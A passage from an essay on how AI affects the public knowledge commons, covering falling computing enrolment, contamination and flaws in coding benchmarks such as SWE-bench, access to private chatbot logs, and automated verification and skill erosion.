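The supply of newcomers is also falling. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 American enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6 per cent. The figures are preliminary, and the centre will publish final ones in January.

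The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability, limits on federal loans to graduate students and AI-related uncertainty in technology fields as influences on this year's enrolment. Affordability can't easily explain why computing shrank while health subjects grew, and the loan limits don't apply to undergraduates. Uncertainty about technology jobs is a better explanation, but the figures don't show why any student chose another subject.

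Nothing links the 12 per cent drop in students to a smaller commons. If the drop lasts, though, fewer people will be trained to contribute code and to check it. That loss may be less than 12 per cent if the missing students mainly wanted a well-paid job and had little interest in programming.

### Tests built from public work

Testing an AI requires questions whose answers don't come from the AI or its maker, and volunteers have supplied many of them. Each task in SWE-bench starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a project later fixed. Volunteers wrote the report, the fix that serves as the reference answer, and the tests used for grading. The AI's fix should pass the tests that failed before the original fix, and the tests that already passed should still pass.

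Researchers have used votes on Stack Exchange as evidence of what people prefer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the person who asked had accepted it. An accepted answer with seven upvotes therefore scored 4. The researchers then trained models to pick the higher-scoring of two answers, and Stack Exchange supplied about 70 per cent of the data for this stage. More recent papers, including *WorldPM* (2025) and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), also use the site this way. Wikipedia is a similar reference for facts, but fewer people now edit its English articles than at the peak.

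Public tests stop measuring ability reliably once the answers get into the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had checked. For some tasks, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description. Given a short hint about one task, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

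Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* with 1,589 tasks from 23 copyleft projects, expecting the licences to discourage companies from training on the code. They added 276 tasks from private code bought from start-ups. The Software Freedom Conservancy says companies train on copyleft code anyway, so the licences may offer little protection. OpenAI found that models had memorised some of the copyleft tasks, but less often and less completely than those in the older test. The licences may be the reason, or the projects may be less well known.

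Another defence is to test models on work newer than their training data. *SWE-MERA* (Adamenko, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) continually collects new problem reports from GitHub, and *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tests AI reviewers against human comments on recent pull requests. This kind of evaluation depends on new contributions more than training does, because a company can train on the same text many times, but a test loses its value when models have seen the answers. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), other sites soon copy newly released tests, which makes the tests hard to keep out of training data.

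Little new work is needed, since the public part of SWE-Bench Pro came from only 11 projects. A few busy projects could supply enough tasks even if the commons shrank a lot. Quality is a greater worry, because if AI writes the report, the fix and the review comments, a test built from them partly measures whether one model's output matches another's. This follows from how the tests work, but these studies don't measure how much it has already happened.

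Companies can also pay experts to write tests in private, as OpenAI now recommends. This avoids leaks, but outsiders can't inspect the questions. As a compromise, *SWE Atlas* (2026) bases its code-restructuring tasks on real changes that open source projects have accepted, but has experts write new task descriptions.

### Questions that only the company sees

Ibrahim and Zaki point out that a public question leaves behind a searchable answer and the judgement of people who have faced the same problem. A private chat leaves neither, so if a chatbot recommends an unsafe way to store passwords and the user doesn't notice, nobody else can see the mistake and correct it. The company may still use the exchange for training, since all six AI developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) train on people's chats.

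*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* notes that Stack Overflow's decline could mean that people reason less, or that they reason just as much in places researchers can't see. Researchers have measured the fall in public questions, but not how many AI mistakes outsiders miss as a result. Stack Overflow was also never a full record of such mistakes, since most of its questions were about software, not AI answers.

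Researchers have found ways to see some private chats. WildChat came from free chatbots that researchers put online to collect conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) considers it probably the best public collection, but heavy users are overrepresented. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations that users had made public through a link, and people probably share those that went unusually well or badly. Relying on companies' own summaries is also risky, since *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that company reports on how people use chatbots left out erotic conversations entirely.

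Europe's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, so researchers can get complete chat histories from users without the company's cooperation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), about 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories and donated more than 125,000 conversations to researchers, who paid them $5 each. The sample is small, but researchers could use the same method for other chatbots.

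Companies could also share records directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which had to appeal to harmed users for their chats, proposes that companies give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases. A similar scheme could cover wrong answers about code or medicine. Privacy is the main obstacle. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that removing names is not enough, because unusual wording can identify a person. It recommends limiting who can see the logs and points to ShareLM, which collects chats with users' consent.

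### Letting computers do the checking

A smaller commons would matter less if computers could check AI's work, and in some fields they can. Proof software such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it and however many people could follow it. Tests can check a program in seconds, and an AI reviewer can read every proposed change when human maintainers are overloaded. If these methods keep improving, society might manage without public forums and need only a few people who can state clearly what they want.

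This reply is strongest for proofs. A person still has to judge whether the statement proved is the one they wanted. If the calendar code returned 1 January 2000 for every input, a proof that it always returns a valid date would still be correct. Reading a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, so fewer people are needed, but they must understand the subject. Lean proofs often build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers maintain, so this kind of checking also relies on a commons.

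Tests are less conclusive because they cover only what somebody thought to test. Adamenko and colleagues cite a finding that 31.08 per cent of the fixes that passed SWE-bench did so because its tests were inadequate. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task that asked for one space at the start of a line, while the hidden tests required two, so any model that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

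OpenAI's audit also compared AI reviewers with human ones. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from 731. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who read their summaries made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. The engineers and agents disagreed most over tests that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all 731 tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. The agents made an audit of this scale affordable, but they were weakest at spotting these inadequate tests. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed faults.

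Good automatic checking can also erode the skills of the people who must take over when it fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays for staff to practise only while the practice is worth the cost. In their invented example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent, so the organisation stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation's staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent at an organisation with the weaker checker. Gan and Gan say existing evidence, including the Polish study and research on airline pilots, does not isolate this mechanism.

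People can also practise in private, however. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Software companies could similarly have engineers look for planted errors without AI and measure how many they miss. But this would train only a company's own staff, whereas anyone, including students and people outside AI companies, can practise on Stack Overflow or an open source project.
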